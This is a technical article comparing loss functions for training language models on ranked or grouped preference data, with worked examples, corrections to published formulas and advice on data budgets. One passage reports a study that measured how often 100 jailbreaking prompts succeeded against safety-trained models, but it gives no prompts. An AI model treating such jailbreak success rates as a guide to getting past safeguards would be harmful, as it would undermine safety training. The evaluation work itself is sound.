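Yamashita and colleagues keep only the comparison between A and C. Their loss is the negative log of the total Plackett-Luce probability of every full ranking that agrees with the known comparisons. Here those rankings are ABC, ACB and BAC. Their probabilities add up to σ(u_A − u_C), so the loss equals the DPO loss on that one pair.

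The exact sum over rankings and GraphDPO can also differ when they use the same comparisons. Suppose responses A and B each beat C, and all three rewards are equal. The probability that C comes last is 1/3, but GraphDPO multiplies 1/2 by 1/2 and gets 1/4, because it treats the two comparisons as independent even though C is in both. The exact sum follows the Plackett-Luce model more closely, and Yamashita and colleagues report that it gave better results than GraphDPO on programming tasks. The number of rankings grows very quickly with the number of responses, so their algorithm works through subsets of responses instead. With eight responses per prompt, it added less than 0.1 per cent to training time.

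### How Gwon and colleagues derive Multi-DPO

Gwon and colleagues wanted a loss that uses a full ranking at close to the cost of a single comparison. They start with adjacent responses and write the probability of the ranking as

$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\sigma(r_i-r_{i+1})=\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_{i+1}-r_i}}.$$

Maximising this product means minimising the product of the denominators. They then drop the 1 from each denominator, which leaves

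$$\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}e^{\,r_{i+1}-r_i}=e^{\,r_K-r_1}.$$

Every middle response appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the difference between the best and worst responses, which is what DPO trains on with a best-worst pair.

To bring the middle responses back, Gwon and colleagues repeat the argument with every pair instead of only the adjacent ones. A response in place i is preferred in K − i pairs and dispreferred in i − 1, so its reward has a total weight of K − 2i + 1. For four responses the weights are 3, 1, −1 and −3. They divide these by K − 1 and put the sum inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss:

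$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Multi-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{K-2i+1}{K-1}\,u_i\Big).$$

With K = 2, the weights are 1 and −1, and the loss is the same as the DPO loss. With K = 4, the weights are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. In the running example, the weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.27 + 0.07 + 0.6 = 1.43, and the loss is 0.21.

The published formula omits the logarithm of the probability ratio, presumably a misprint, since the paper's formula for ordinary DPO omits it too. Gwon and colleagues also give the number of pairs as (K−1)!, when it is K(K−1)/2. Both equal 6 for four responses, but for nine responses the correct number is 36, not 40,320, so training on all pairs takes far less computation at large K than it would if their formula were right.

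### Problems with the derivation

The product of adjacent probabilities is not a probability distribution over rankings, because the products for all the rankings can add up to more than 1. If three responses are equally good, each adjacent comparison has a probability of 1/2, so each of the six rankings gets 1/4 and the sum is 1.5. With four equally good responses, the sum is 3. Plackett-Luce gives each ranking of three equally good responses 1/6, so the sum is 1.

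The approximation is also hard to justify. Dropping the 1 from 1 + eˣ makes little difference only when eˣ is large, which happens when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order by a wide margin. The appendix supports this step with bounds for three responses, but the upper bound assumes that the model already ranks all three correctly. In the running example, the model does not rank y₁, y₂ and y₃ correctly, and the bound fails, since the quantity that should be at most 1.50 is 1.72. Gwon and colleagues acknowledge that their objective leads to an approximate solution.

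After the approximation, the objective is a weighted sum, which training could increase without limit. The sigmoid prevents this by weakening the gradient as the sum grows, but Gwon and colleagues add it at the end without deriving it.

### When one sigmoid hides a mistake

The more practical weakness of Multi-DPO is that it adds up all the pairwise margins before applying the sigmoid, so a wide margin between the best and worst responses can offset a wrongly ordered pair in the middle of the ranking. The all-pairs loss applies the sigmoid to each margin separately, so a wrongly ordered pair keeps a large gradient regardless of the other margins.

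Suppose the implicit rewards of y₁ to y₄ are 3, −1, 1 and −3. The order of y₂ and y₃ is clearly wrong, but the weighted sum is 5.33 and the loss is only 0.005. The pushes on y₂ and y₃ are +0.0016 and −0.0016, so training on this prompt has almost stopped. With the all-pairs loss, the pushes are +0.16 and −0.16, about a hundred times as large.

A mistake can even lower the Multi-DPO loss. In the running example, y₂ already has too high a reward, and Multi-DPO pushes it up further because second place has a positive weight. Raising u₂ from 0.8 to 8 would reduce the loss from 0.21 to 0.02. The same change would raise the Plackett-Luce loss from 2.15 to 8.01, as shown above.

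A better argument for Multi-DPO than the published one is that it approximates the all-pairs loss well while the margins are small. At the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, its gradients with respect to the rewards of four responses are exactly twice those of the all-pairs loss, so both losses move the model in the same direction. The approximation gets worse as the margins grow. Multi-DPO's weighted sum is K/2 times the average pairwise margin, so increasing the number of responses, K, has a similar effect to increasing β and makes the approximation worsen sooner.

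| Loss for a full ranking | Value at the start | Value in the example | Push on y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best-worst pair | 0.69 | 0.29 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Plackett-Luce | 3.18 | 2.15 | +0.69 | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.66 |
| All-pairs, six pairs | 0.69 | 0.43 | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| Multi-DPO | 0.69 | 0.21 | +0.19 | +0.06 | −0.06 | −0.19 |

### Losses for two groups

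Now suppose each response is labelled only as good (y₁ and y₂) or bad (y₃ and y₄). The model already ranks both good responses above both bad ones, so it makes no mistake on this prompt, and training can only widen the gap.

Leng and colleagues compare four losses for data of this kind. In the formulas below, P is the preferred group, with $n_P$ responses, N is the dispreferred group, with $n_N$ responses, and $\bar u$ is a group's average implicit reward.

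| Loss | Formula | Push on preferred response i |
|---|---|---|
| All-pairs | $\frac{1}{n_P n_N}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}-\log\sigma(u_i-u_j)$ | $\frac{1}{n_P n_N}\sum_{j\in N}\sigma(u_j-u_i)$ |
| Mean-margin | $-\log\sigma(\bar u_P-\bar u_N)$ | $\frac{1}{n_P}\,\sigma(\bar u_N-\bar u_P)$ |
| MPO | $-\log\rho$, where $\rho=\sum_{i\in P}s_i$ and $s_i=e^{u_i}/\sum_{k\in P\cup N}e^{u_k}$ | $s_i\,(1/\rho-1)$ |
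| Softmax | $\frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{i\in P}-\log p_i$, where $p_i=e^{u_i}/(e^{u_i}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{u_j})$ | $\frac{1}{n_P}(1-p_i)$ |

With one response in each group, all four are DPO.

Two of these losses come from work on recommender systems, where the data usually contain one item the user chose and many the user did not. *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking* (2024) compares the chosen item with the average of the others, an early form of the mean-margin loss. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) compares the chosen item with all the others at once. Leng and colleagues extend both losses to several preferred responses. The extended softmax loss is the same as GraphDPO when the labels form only two levels.

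| Loss for two groups | Value at the start | Value in the example | Push on y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs, four pairs | 0.69 | 0.31 | +0.15 | +0.12 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Mean-margin | 0.69 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| MPO | 0.69 | 0.30 | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Softmax | 1.10 | 0.54 | +0.23 | +0.19 | −0.25 | −0.17 |

At the start of training, all four losses update the model in the same direction on any one prompt, whatever the group sizes. These directions diverge only as the responses' implicit rewards diverge, so a short run on a few hundred prompts may end before the choice of loss has made much difference.

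Later in training, the losses differ mainly in how they treat a preferred response whose implicit reward is lower than the other's. The all-pairs and softmax losses push hardest on that response, which here is y₁. The mean-margin loss pushes equally on both. MPO, the loss that Gupta and colleagues propose, pushes hardest on the preferred response with the higher implicit reward.

If the implicit reward of y₁ fell as far as −8, the all-pairs loss would push it up with a strength of 0.50, the most it can give to one of two preferred responses. MPO would push it up with a strength of less than 0.0001, and the MPO loss would rise only from 0.30 to 0.48. This is because MPO measures the probability that the top response of the four comes from the preferred group, and one strong preferred response is enough to make that probability high.

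MPO lets the model avoid learning y₁, which helps if y₁ is a bad response that the judge put in the wrong group. However, if y₁ is a good but unusual answer, the model may learn only the more familiar one.

MPO does not measure whether *all* the preferred responses beat all the dispreferred ones. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of that is 0.43 in the example, compared with 0.74 for MPO's weaker condition. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, derive the exact formula, which sums over every possible order of the preferred responses, and replace it with a simpler upper bound on the loss. (Their method is unrelated to Multi-DPO, despite the name.) For $n_P$ preferred responses the bound is, apart from a constant,

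$$-\sum_{i\in P}u_i+n_P\log\sum_{k\in P\cup N}e^{u_k}.$$

The push on a preferred response is $1-n_P s_i$, which becomes negative once the response's share $s_i$ exceeds $1/n_P$. The loss therefore pulls all the preferred responses towards equal rewards, although the labels do not imply that they are equally good. With one preferred response, the bound is exact and matches the softmax loss. Zhu, Steck and colleagues consider that the exact sum takes too much computation even for moderately sized groups, but Yamashita and colleagues' result suggests that there is little need to avoid it with eight or fewer responses.

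### Why loss values cannot be compared

In the example, the softmax loss is 0.54 and the MPO loss is 0.30, but this does not mean that MPO fits the data better, because both losses are computed for the same model on the same prompt. The softmax loss also started higher, at 1.10 instead of 0.69, because it compares each preferred response with two others instead of one. The Plackett-Luce loss for four responses starts at log 24, or 3.18.

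Loss values are not always comparable within one loss either. At the start of training, the MPO loss is 0.29 for a prompt with three preferred responses out of four and 1.39 for a prompt with one out of four. If group sizes vary between prompts, part of any difference in loss between two batches comes from the mix of group sizes in each.

The size of the push on each response also varies. The original softmax paper attributes its larger and more useful gradients to using several dispreferred items. Some of the increase follows directly from the number of dispreferred responses. At the start of training, the push on a single preferred response is 0.5 with one dispreferred response, 0.67 with two and 0.89 with eight. With plain gradient descent, this has the same effect on the preferred response as a higher learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each step by the recent size of the gradient,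 so they remove most of an increase that is the same for every prompt, but not the differences between prompts.

A fairer measure is how often the implicit rewards order held-out pairs correctly, because it means the same thing whichever loss was used in training.

### Using the scores themselves

Suppose the judge gave the four responses scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, turn such scores into target shares and train the model to match them. Their loss, InfoNCA, is

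$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}t_i\log s_i,\qquad t_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},\qquad s_i=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is the judge's score and α controls how sharply the targets favour the best response. With α = 1, the loss in the example is 1.12.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Target share | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
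| Model's share | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Push | +0.38 | −0.17 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

The push is the target share minus the model's share. It is negative for y₂, a good response with a score of 4, because the model already gives it too large a share. Unlike DPO, this loss has a stopping point. Training on this prompt ends when the difference between any two responses' implicit rewards equals the difference between their scores divided by α. With α = 1, for example, y₁'s implicit reward should end up 1 above y₂'s and 4 above y₄'s.

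The lowest possible value of this loss is the entropy of the targets, 0.77 here. Chen and colleagues write that the loss reaches zero at the optimum, but this is true only if the targets put all the probability on one response. An InfoNCA loss that levels off well above zero therefore does not by itself mean that training has failed.

InfoNCA reduces to DPO when there are two responses (K = 2) and α approaches zero. With two responses and a larger α, it is a softened DPO that gives the preferred response a target share below 1. With four responses and α near zero, the target for y₁ approaches 1 and the loss becomes the first stage of Plackett-Luce, so the order of the other three responses does not affect the loss.

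The choice of α therefore matters, since the target for y₁ in the example is 0.88 at α = 0.5 and 0.36 at α = 5. A judge who gives nearly every response a 4 or a 5 also produces much flatter targets than one who uses the whole scale. Gupta and colleagues criticise InfoNCA for this dependence on well-calibrated scores. The derivation also assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, which is not true of UltraFeedback.

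Chen and colleagues propose a second loss, NCA, which does not reduce to DPO even with two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[t_i\log\sigma(u_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-u_i)\Big].$$

The other losses depend only on differences between implicit rewards. Lowering every reward for a prompt by the same amount therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the gradients with respect to those rewards sum to zero. NCA also constrains the level of each reward. It is meant to stop the probability of preferred responses from falling during training, which DPO and InfoNCA allow as long as the probability of dispreferred responses falls faster.

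Some judges give several scores per response, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a set of target shares for each aspect, such as honesty or helpfulness, and train on a weighted average of these sets. The loss has the same form as InfoNCA. Averaging keeps some of the disagreement between aspects, so if y₁ is the most helpful response and y₂ the most honest, both can have large targets.

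### Weighting a group loss by score

A weighted version of MPO, W-MPO, uses the scores more lightly. Gupta and colleagues split the responses at the prompt's mean score and add a bonus to each implicit reward before computing the MPO loss:

$$u_i'=u_i+\alpha_w\,\big|S_i-\bar S\big|,$$

where $S_i$ is the response's score and $\bar S$ the mean for the prompt. With scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, the mean is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 1 and 2. If $\alpha_w$ is 0.5, the pushes on the four responses become +0.14, +0.12, −0.12 and −0.14. Unweighted MPO pushed harder on y₂ and y₃, and the bonus moves the emphasis to the best and worst responses. With two responses, both are equally far from the mean, so the bonuses cancel and the loss is DPO.

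The bonus strengthens the push on an unusually bad response but can weaken the push on an unusually good one, although Gupta and colleagues say that it increases the influence of unusual responses. At the start of training, with scores of 5, 2, 2 and 2, the bonus reduces the push on the best response from 0.75 to 0.59, because the loss is computed as if that response were already ahead. With scores of 4, 4, 4 and 1, it strengthens the push on the worst response from −0.25 to −0.41.

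A response with a score close to the mean gets almost no bonus, but it still counts in its group. A small scoring error can therefore move it into the other group and reverse the direction in which training pushes its probability.

### How label errors affect training

Under the Plackett-Luce loss, ranking the worst response first does more damage than swapping the middle two. At the start of training, the loss pushes the responses in places one to four by +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. If a labeller swaps places two and three, the push on each of those responses changes by 0.5. If the labeller puts the worst response first, its push changes by 1.83, from strongly down to strongly up.

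Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of error on UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt. They either swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores or moved a lower-ranked response to first place. They then measured how well each trained model's implicit rewards reproduced clean rankings of held-out responses, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random order.

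| Errors in the training rankings | DPO, 0.6B model | Plackett-Luce, 0.6B | DPO, 8B model | Plackett-Luce, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every ranking | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| Lower-ranked response first in every ranking | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.039 | 0.103 |

Swapping near-ties in every ranking reduced performance by only about 0.04 with either loss. With a false winner in every ranking, DPO learned almost nothing, while Plackett-Luce learned somewhat more, probably because the later stages of its ranking still have the remaining responses in the right order. A single pair with a false winner has nothing else to learn from. When 40 per cent of rankings had a false winner, the two losses performed equally well for the small model, and Plackett-Luce was only 0.02 ahead for the large one.

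Wu and colleagues also propose a variant of the Plackett-Luce loss that mixes in a small share ρ of the loss for the worst possible ranking, which is the reverse of the model's current order. In the running example with ρ = 0.05, the loss rises from 2.15 to 2.28. The extra term grows as the implicit rewards move apart, so it discourages overconfidence. When every ranking had a false winner, this variant raised τ from 0.119 to 0.154 for the small model and from 0.103 to 0.146 for the large one. With clean labels, it lowered τ by 0.01 to 0.02.

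The experiment covers only the Plackett-Luce and pairwise losses. For the others, the last column of this table follows from their formulas.

| Labels | Loss | What it leaves out | Sensitivity to label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | DPO | All other responses | High, since a false winner reverses the whole signal |
| Full ranking | Plackett-Luce | Size of the gaps, ties | High for a false winner, low for swapped near-ties |
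| Full ranking | All-pairs | Size of the gaps | In proportion to the number of pairs in the wrong order |
| Full ranking, ideally with scores | LiPO-λ | Most of the order among the lowest responses | Low for near-ties if there are scores, high for errors near the top |
| Full ranking | Multi-DPO | Mistakes in the middle once the total margin is wide | Low for swapped middle responses, high for a false best or worst |
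| Ranking with ties | GraphDPO | Size of the gaps | As for Plackett-Luce, but near-ties do no harm if the judge marks them as ties |
| Partial order | Exact Plackett-Luce sum | Size of the gaps | Low where the judge leaves doubtful pairs unordered |
| Two groups | All-pairs | Order within each group | High for a bad response in the preferred group, which gets the strongest push |
| Two groups | Mean-margin | Differences within each group | Moderate, since every response in a group gets the same push |
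| Two groups | MPO | Order within each group, preferred responses that fall behind | Low for a bad response in the preferred group, high for a good one in the dispreferred group |
| Two groups | Softmax | Order within each group | High for errors in either group |
| Scores | InfoNCA | Nothing, if α suits the scale | High, since the size of each score matters as well as the order |
| Scores | W-MPO | Exact order within each group | High for scores near the mean, where a small error changes the group |

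## Collecting and ranking extra responses for a small dataset

Suppose a developer has 2,000 prompts with two responses each. Moving to four responses per prompt (K = 4) takes another 4,000 responses and a way of ranking them. The developer could instead collect 4,000 responses to 2,000 new prompts. Both plans end with 8,000 responses, either as 2,000 ranked lists of four or as 4,000 pairs. Which plan is better depends on where the responses come from, how much each judgement costs and how often the judge is wrong.

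### Where the responses come from

The cheapest source of extra responses is the model being trained. Using it also matches the original DPO setup, in which the reference model generates the responses. But its answers tend to resemble one another, and on a hard prompt all of them may be wrong. A stronger model writes better answers, and a pool of several models gives more variety.

The source of the responses seems to matter little for general ability. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models of seven or eight billion parameters on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from different sources. Each model's average score on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks varied by at most two points across sources. These benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, so they may miss differences in how well a model writes.

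Safety training gave very different results. They repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset and then tried 100 jailbreaking prompts, which are meant to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4o rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 counting as a successful attack. A cruder test looked only for keywords. The figures below are averages over the six models.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Successful attacks, GPT-4o rating | Successful attacks, keyword test |
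|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4o | From the trained model | 54% | 77% |
| From a larger open model | From the trained model | 55% | 85% |
| Best of a pool of 11 models | Worst of the same pool | 22% | 36% |
| Best from the trained model | Worst from the trained model | 14% | 54% |

When GPT-4o supplied every preferred response, the training loss fell almost to zero in the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the preferred responses from the dispreferred ones almost perfectly. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model learned superficial differences between the two sources instead of learning to be safe. This agrees with Pukdee and colleagues' proof that DPO on such pairs trains a model to tell the two sources apart. The differences are hard to remove. In a similar dataset with human-chosen preferred responses, matching the average lengths lowered the attack success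 rate only from 51 to 49 per cent, and cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60 per cent.

The evidence against mixed pools is weaker. In the first two rows of the table, responses were labelled as preferred or rejected by source alone, so the source and the labelling method changed together. In the last two rows, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. The trained model's own responses did better by 8 points on GPT-4o's rating, but the mixed pool did better by 18 points on the keyword test. These results most clearly suggest that responses should not be labelled by source.

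All these runs used pairs, but a list of four responses can have the same problem. If a developer adds two responses from a small model to an existing pair written by GPT-4, the small model's responses will probably rank in the bottom two on most prompts. The developer can check for this before training by comparing the average rank of each source. Drawing all four responses from one source avoids the problem but means replacing the two that already exist.

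### What a judgement costs

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts one human preference label at $0.67 and one GPT-4o label at $0.0011, about 600 times less. The GPT-4o figure assumes a price of $2.50 per million tokens, so it covers only about 440 tokens, fewer than two average UltraFeedback responses contain. GPT-4o annotation for Tülu 3 cost just under four cents per prompt. Even at that rate, scoring four responses to each of 2,000 prompts would cost about $75.

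With human judges, cost can determine whether to collect lists or pairs. Ranking four responses takes up to five pairwise comparisons, so 2,000 lists could cost $6,700, while 4,000 pairs cost $2,680. That $2,680 would pay for only 800 lists. Five comparisons within one list carry no more information than five separate pairs, and they cover one prompt instead of five. If labellers compare two responses at a time and enough prompts are available, pairs are therefore the better choice. Lists make more sense when labellers can rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT.

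A reward model scores each response separately, so scoring 8,000 responses takes the same amount of compute under either plan, and a developer can run the model on their own hardware. Language-model judges can score responses together or separately. Cui and colleagues showed GPT-4 all four responses together to keep its scores consistent, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score each response separately. With any of these methods, the same judge should score the old and new responses, because a difference between two judges can otherwise look like a difference in response quality.

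### 4,000 pairs or 2,000 lists of four

A ranking of four responses carries about as much Fisher information as 3.8 pairs, as calculated earlier, so 2,000 lists are equivalent to about 7,700 pairs, nearly twice the 4,000 in the other plan. But that calculation leaves out the benefit of new prompts, and several judgements on one prompt are not independent evidence about how to answer others.

When the aim is to learn one general preference, such as how much users value short answers, each prompt gives an estimate with two sources of error. The first is noise in the judge's comparisons, which ranking more responses per prompt partly averages out. The second is the prompt itself, because brevity matters more in a text message than in a tutorial, and a judge who misreads the question may misjudge every response to it. More responses to the same prompt do not reduce this second error.

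Let w be the variance due to noise in one pair, b the variance between prompts, and g the number of pairs that one prompt's responses are worth (1 for a pair, 3.8 for a ranked list of four). The average over N prompts then has a variance of

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(b+\frac{w}{g}\Big).$$

| Variance between prompts (b), relative to noise (w) | Variance with 2,000 lists, relative to 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|
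| 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.63 |

The lists are better when b is less than about 0.48w, meaning that the estimates from two separate pairs on the same prompt have a correlation below about 0.32. A noisy judge and a preference that applies across all tasks favour lists over more prompts.

The formula also shows that adding responses to existing prompts always helps, because w/g falls while N stays the same. A developer who can't get more prompts, perhaps because they come from a few specialists, only has to decide whether the improvement is worth the cost.

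A theorem about reinforcement learning has a similar structure. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between a model's measured performance on n prompts with K responses each and its true performance. The part due to sampling is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}.$$

With 8,000 responses in total, the second term of the bound is the same under both plans, but the first is larger with fewer prompts, so the sum is 24 per cent larger for 2,000 prompts than for 4,000. The bound always favours more prompts because each response already has its own reward, and comparing responses within a prompt adds nothing. It is therefore a poor guide to DPO, which learns only from such comparisons.

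In experiments with offline DPO, adding prompts has tended to help more than adding pairs per prompt. The Tülu 3 developers found that new prompts improved their models. When they expanded UltraFeedback from one pair per prompt to about six, using the four responses it already had for each prompt, average performance stayed about the same. That test used plain DPO on about 64,000 prompts, where the noise was already well averaged out, so it is weaker evidence for a dataset of 2,000.

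More prompts do not always help either. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO performance did not rise steadily with more data, so its developers tuned the dataset size like any other training setting. Adding programming prompts even lowered scores on programming benchmarks.

### Group size in reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, also has to divide a budget between prompts and responses. For each prompt it draws a group of G responses from the current model, scores them, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If a checker marks k of the responses correct and the rest wrong, the update for that prompt is

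$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for the correct and the wrong responses. This form comes from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With two responses, one of them correct, the update points in the same direction as the DPO gradient for that pair. With a larger group, its direction is that of the mean-margin loss. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) gives a proof that both methods use the same pairwise terms with different positive weights, provided that GRPO's limit on large updates is left out.

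If GRPO is so close to DPO, large groups may be unnecessary. *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* tested this, and Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, reports that groups of two responses per prompt matched groups of sixteen, with a caveat about difficult prompts.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained seven-billion-parameter models on maths problems with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Groups of 32 gave the best results for a given number of problems. For a given amount of computation, small groups were better when the budget was low and large groups when it was high.

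Difficulty matters because a group whose responses are all right or all wrong gives GRPO no training signal. Bay and Yearick calculate how large a group must be for its average update to reach 95 per cent of the size of a very large group's. A problem the model solves half the time needs 11 responses, and one it solves 5 per cent of the time needs 69. They estimate from recorded success rates for 215,608 maths problems that 44 per cent of groups of eight would give no training signal.

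This part also applies to offline DPO whenever a checker marks each response right or wrong. A prompt is usable only if it has at least one right and one wrong response, and the chance of that depends on K.

| Model's success rate on the prompt | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 32% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% | 56% |

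With 8,000 responses and a success rate of 50 per cent, collecting two responses per prompt yields about 2,000 usable prompts, and collecting four yields 1,750. At a success rate of 5 per cent, four responses per prompt yield almost as many usable prompts as two, 371 compared with 380. If the developer has only 2,000 prompts, moving from two responses to four at that 5 per cent rate nearly doubles the number of usable prompts, from 190 to 371.

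The finding that two responses per prompt are enough for GRPO does not carry over to offline DPO. GRPO draws new responses each time it returns to a prompt, so a prompt that gave no learning signal on one visit may give one on the next. Offline DPO uses the same responses on every pass. Tan and colleagues found that reusing problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but each reuse came with fresh responses, so the result can't be assumed to hold for a small DPO dataset. Even with fresh responses, reusing problems 100 times led to overfitting. GRPO on maths problems also has a reliable checker, whereas most preference data depend on a judge who makes mistakes.

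### Why close responses end up in the wrong order

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge orders two responses correctly 95 per cent of the time if their rewards differ by 3, but only 73 per cent of the time if they differ by 1. Adding responses makes small differences more common. If four responses are spread evenly over a reward range of 3, neighbouring responses differ by 1. With eight, they differ by 0.43, and the judge orders them correctly 61 per cent of the time.

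A complete ranking is correct only if every response is in the right place. If four responses have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the Plackett-Luce model gives the correct order a probability of 31 per cent. Most rankings in such a dataset would therefore contain at least one error, even though the judge almost always ranks the best response above the worst. Four samples from one model may have rewards that are even closer together.

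In Wu and colleagues' experiment with UltraFeedback rankings, swapping neighbouring responses did far less damage than ranking the wrong response first. A developer with a limited budget for checking labels should therefore spend it on checking the top-ranked response. If the judge can't separate two responses, marking them as tied and using a loss that accepts ties avoids training on an arbitrary preference.

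Wu and colleagues' robust ranking loss, which mixes in a small share ρ of the loss for the worst possible ranking, improves results modestly. With the closest neighbours swapped in every ranking, ρ = 0.05 raised τ from 0.244 to 0.262 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 0.322 to 0.327 for the 8-billion-parameter model. ρ needs to be set carefully, since with a false winner in every ranking, ρ = 0.10 did slightly worse than no correction.

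They also tested the loss in online training, where the current model wrote new responses and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Model size | Correction | Wins with K = 2 | Wins with K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | None | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.6 billion | ρ = 0.02 | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion | None | 25.0% | 23.8% |
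| 8 billion | ρ = 0.05 | 27.7% | 28.9% |

Without the correction, four responses did slightly worse than two. With it, they did slightly better, but the correction also improved results with two responses. In these rows, the correction made more difference than the number of responses. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result for uncorrected lists to the finer distinctions the reward model has to make.

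Another way to deal with errors is to compare groups of responses instead of ranking individual ones. In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this with the mean-margin loss, a method they call mDPO. They collected responses from Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters and labelled every response from the larger model as preferred. Such labels are right on average but often wrong for a single pair. Suppose the larger model's response is better 70 per cent of the time. If quality varies independently and follows a bell curve, the average of three responses from the larger model is better than the average of three from the smaller one 82 per cent of the time. With five responses from each, this rises to 88 per cent.

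In the experiment, groups of two and three did better than single responses with these rough labels, but not with labels from GPT-4o. The rough labels also gave worse results than GPT-4o's, although larger groups narrowed the difference. Correcting the labels costs a fraction of a cent each, so it is probably a better first step than generating more responses. Always using the larger model's response as the preferred one also repeats the labelling method that did so badly in safety training.

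Groups of responses are more clearly useful when the preference is about variety, which can't be judged from a single response. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on more than 8,000 fiction prompts, with preferred stories from five genres. The model trained on groups of five stories wrote in a wider range of genres than the one trained on single stories, and its average quality score rose from 10.6 to 11.5 out of 14.

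### Choosing what to label

A developer can also generate many responses and have only a few of them judged. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open models answer each UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model then predicted the quality of each response and estimated its own uncertainty, and a selection rule picked two responses for the judge. The new labels improved the reward model before the next batch. The gains below are averages over four benchmarks after DPO training, and differences of less than 0.8 points could be due to chance.

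| How the pair is chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 4.6 |
| Best of four and a random other one | 4 | 3.6 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 |
| The pair the reward model is least sure about | 2 | 1.6 |
| One predicted to be good, one predicted to be bad (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's response over a 0.6-billion one's | 0 | 13.7 |

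The DRTS rule randomly samples scores for the responses, within the reward model's uncertainty, and uses them to pick one response that looks good and one that looks bad. It did at least as well as judging all 30 responses. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen by DRTS gave better results than training on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. About half of the average gain from DRTS came from AlpacaEval 2, but it also beat random choice on the other three benchmarks.

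Choosing the most uncertain pair, a common idea in active learning, did worse than choosing at random. Such a pair can be informative for training the reward model, but its two answers may be equally good, which gives DPO little to learn from. The method in the last row needs no judge and did best here. However, its pairs were poor for training a reward model, raising the score on a reward-model benchmark by 10 points, against 28 for random pairs. Pukdee and colleagues' result would predict this if the labels mostly reveal which model wrote the response.

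These savings apply only to labelling. Thirty responses for each of 5,000 prompts still means generating 150,000 responses, and a limit of 8,000 responses would cover only about 267 prompts. The experiments trained only on pairs, so they do not show which four responses would make the best list.

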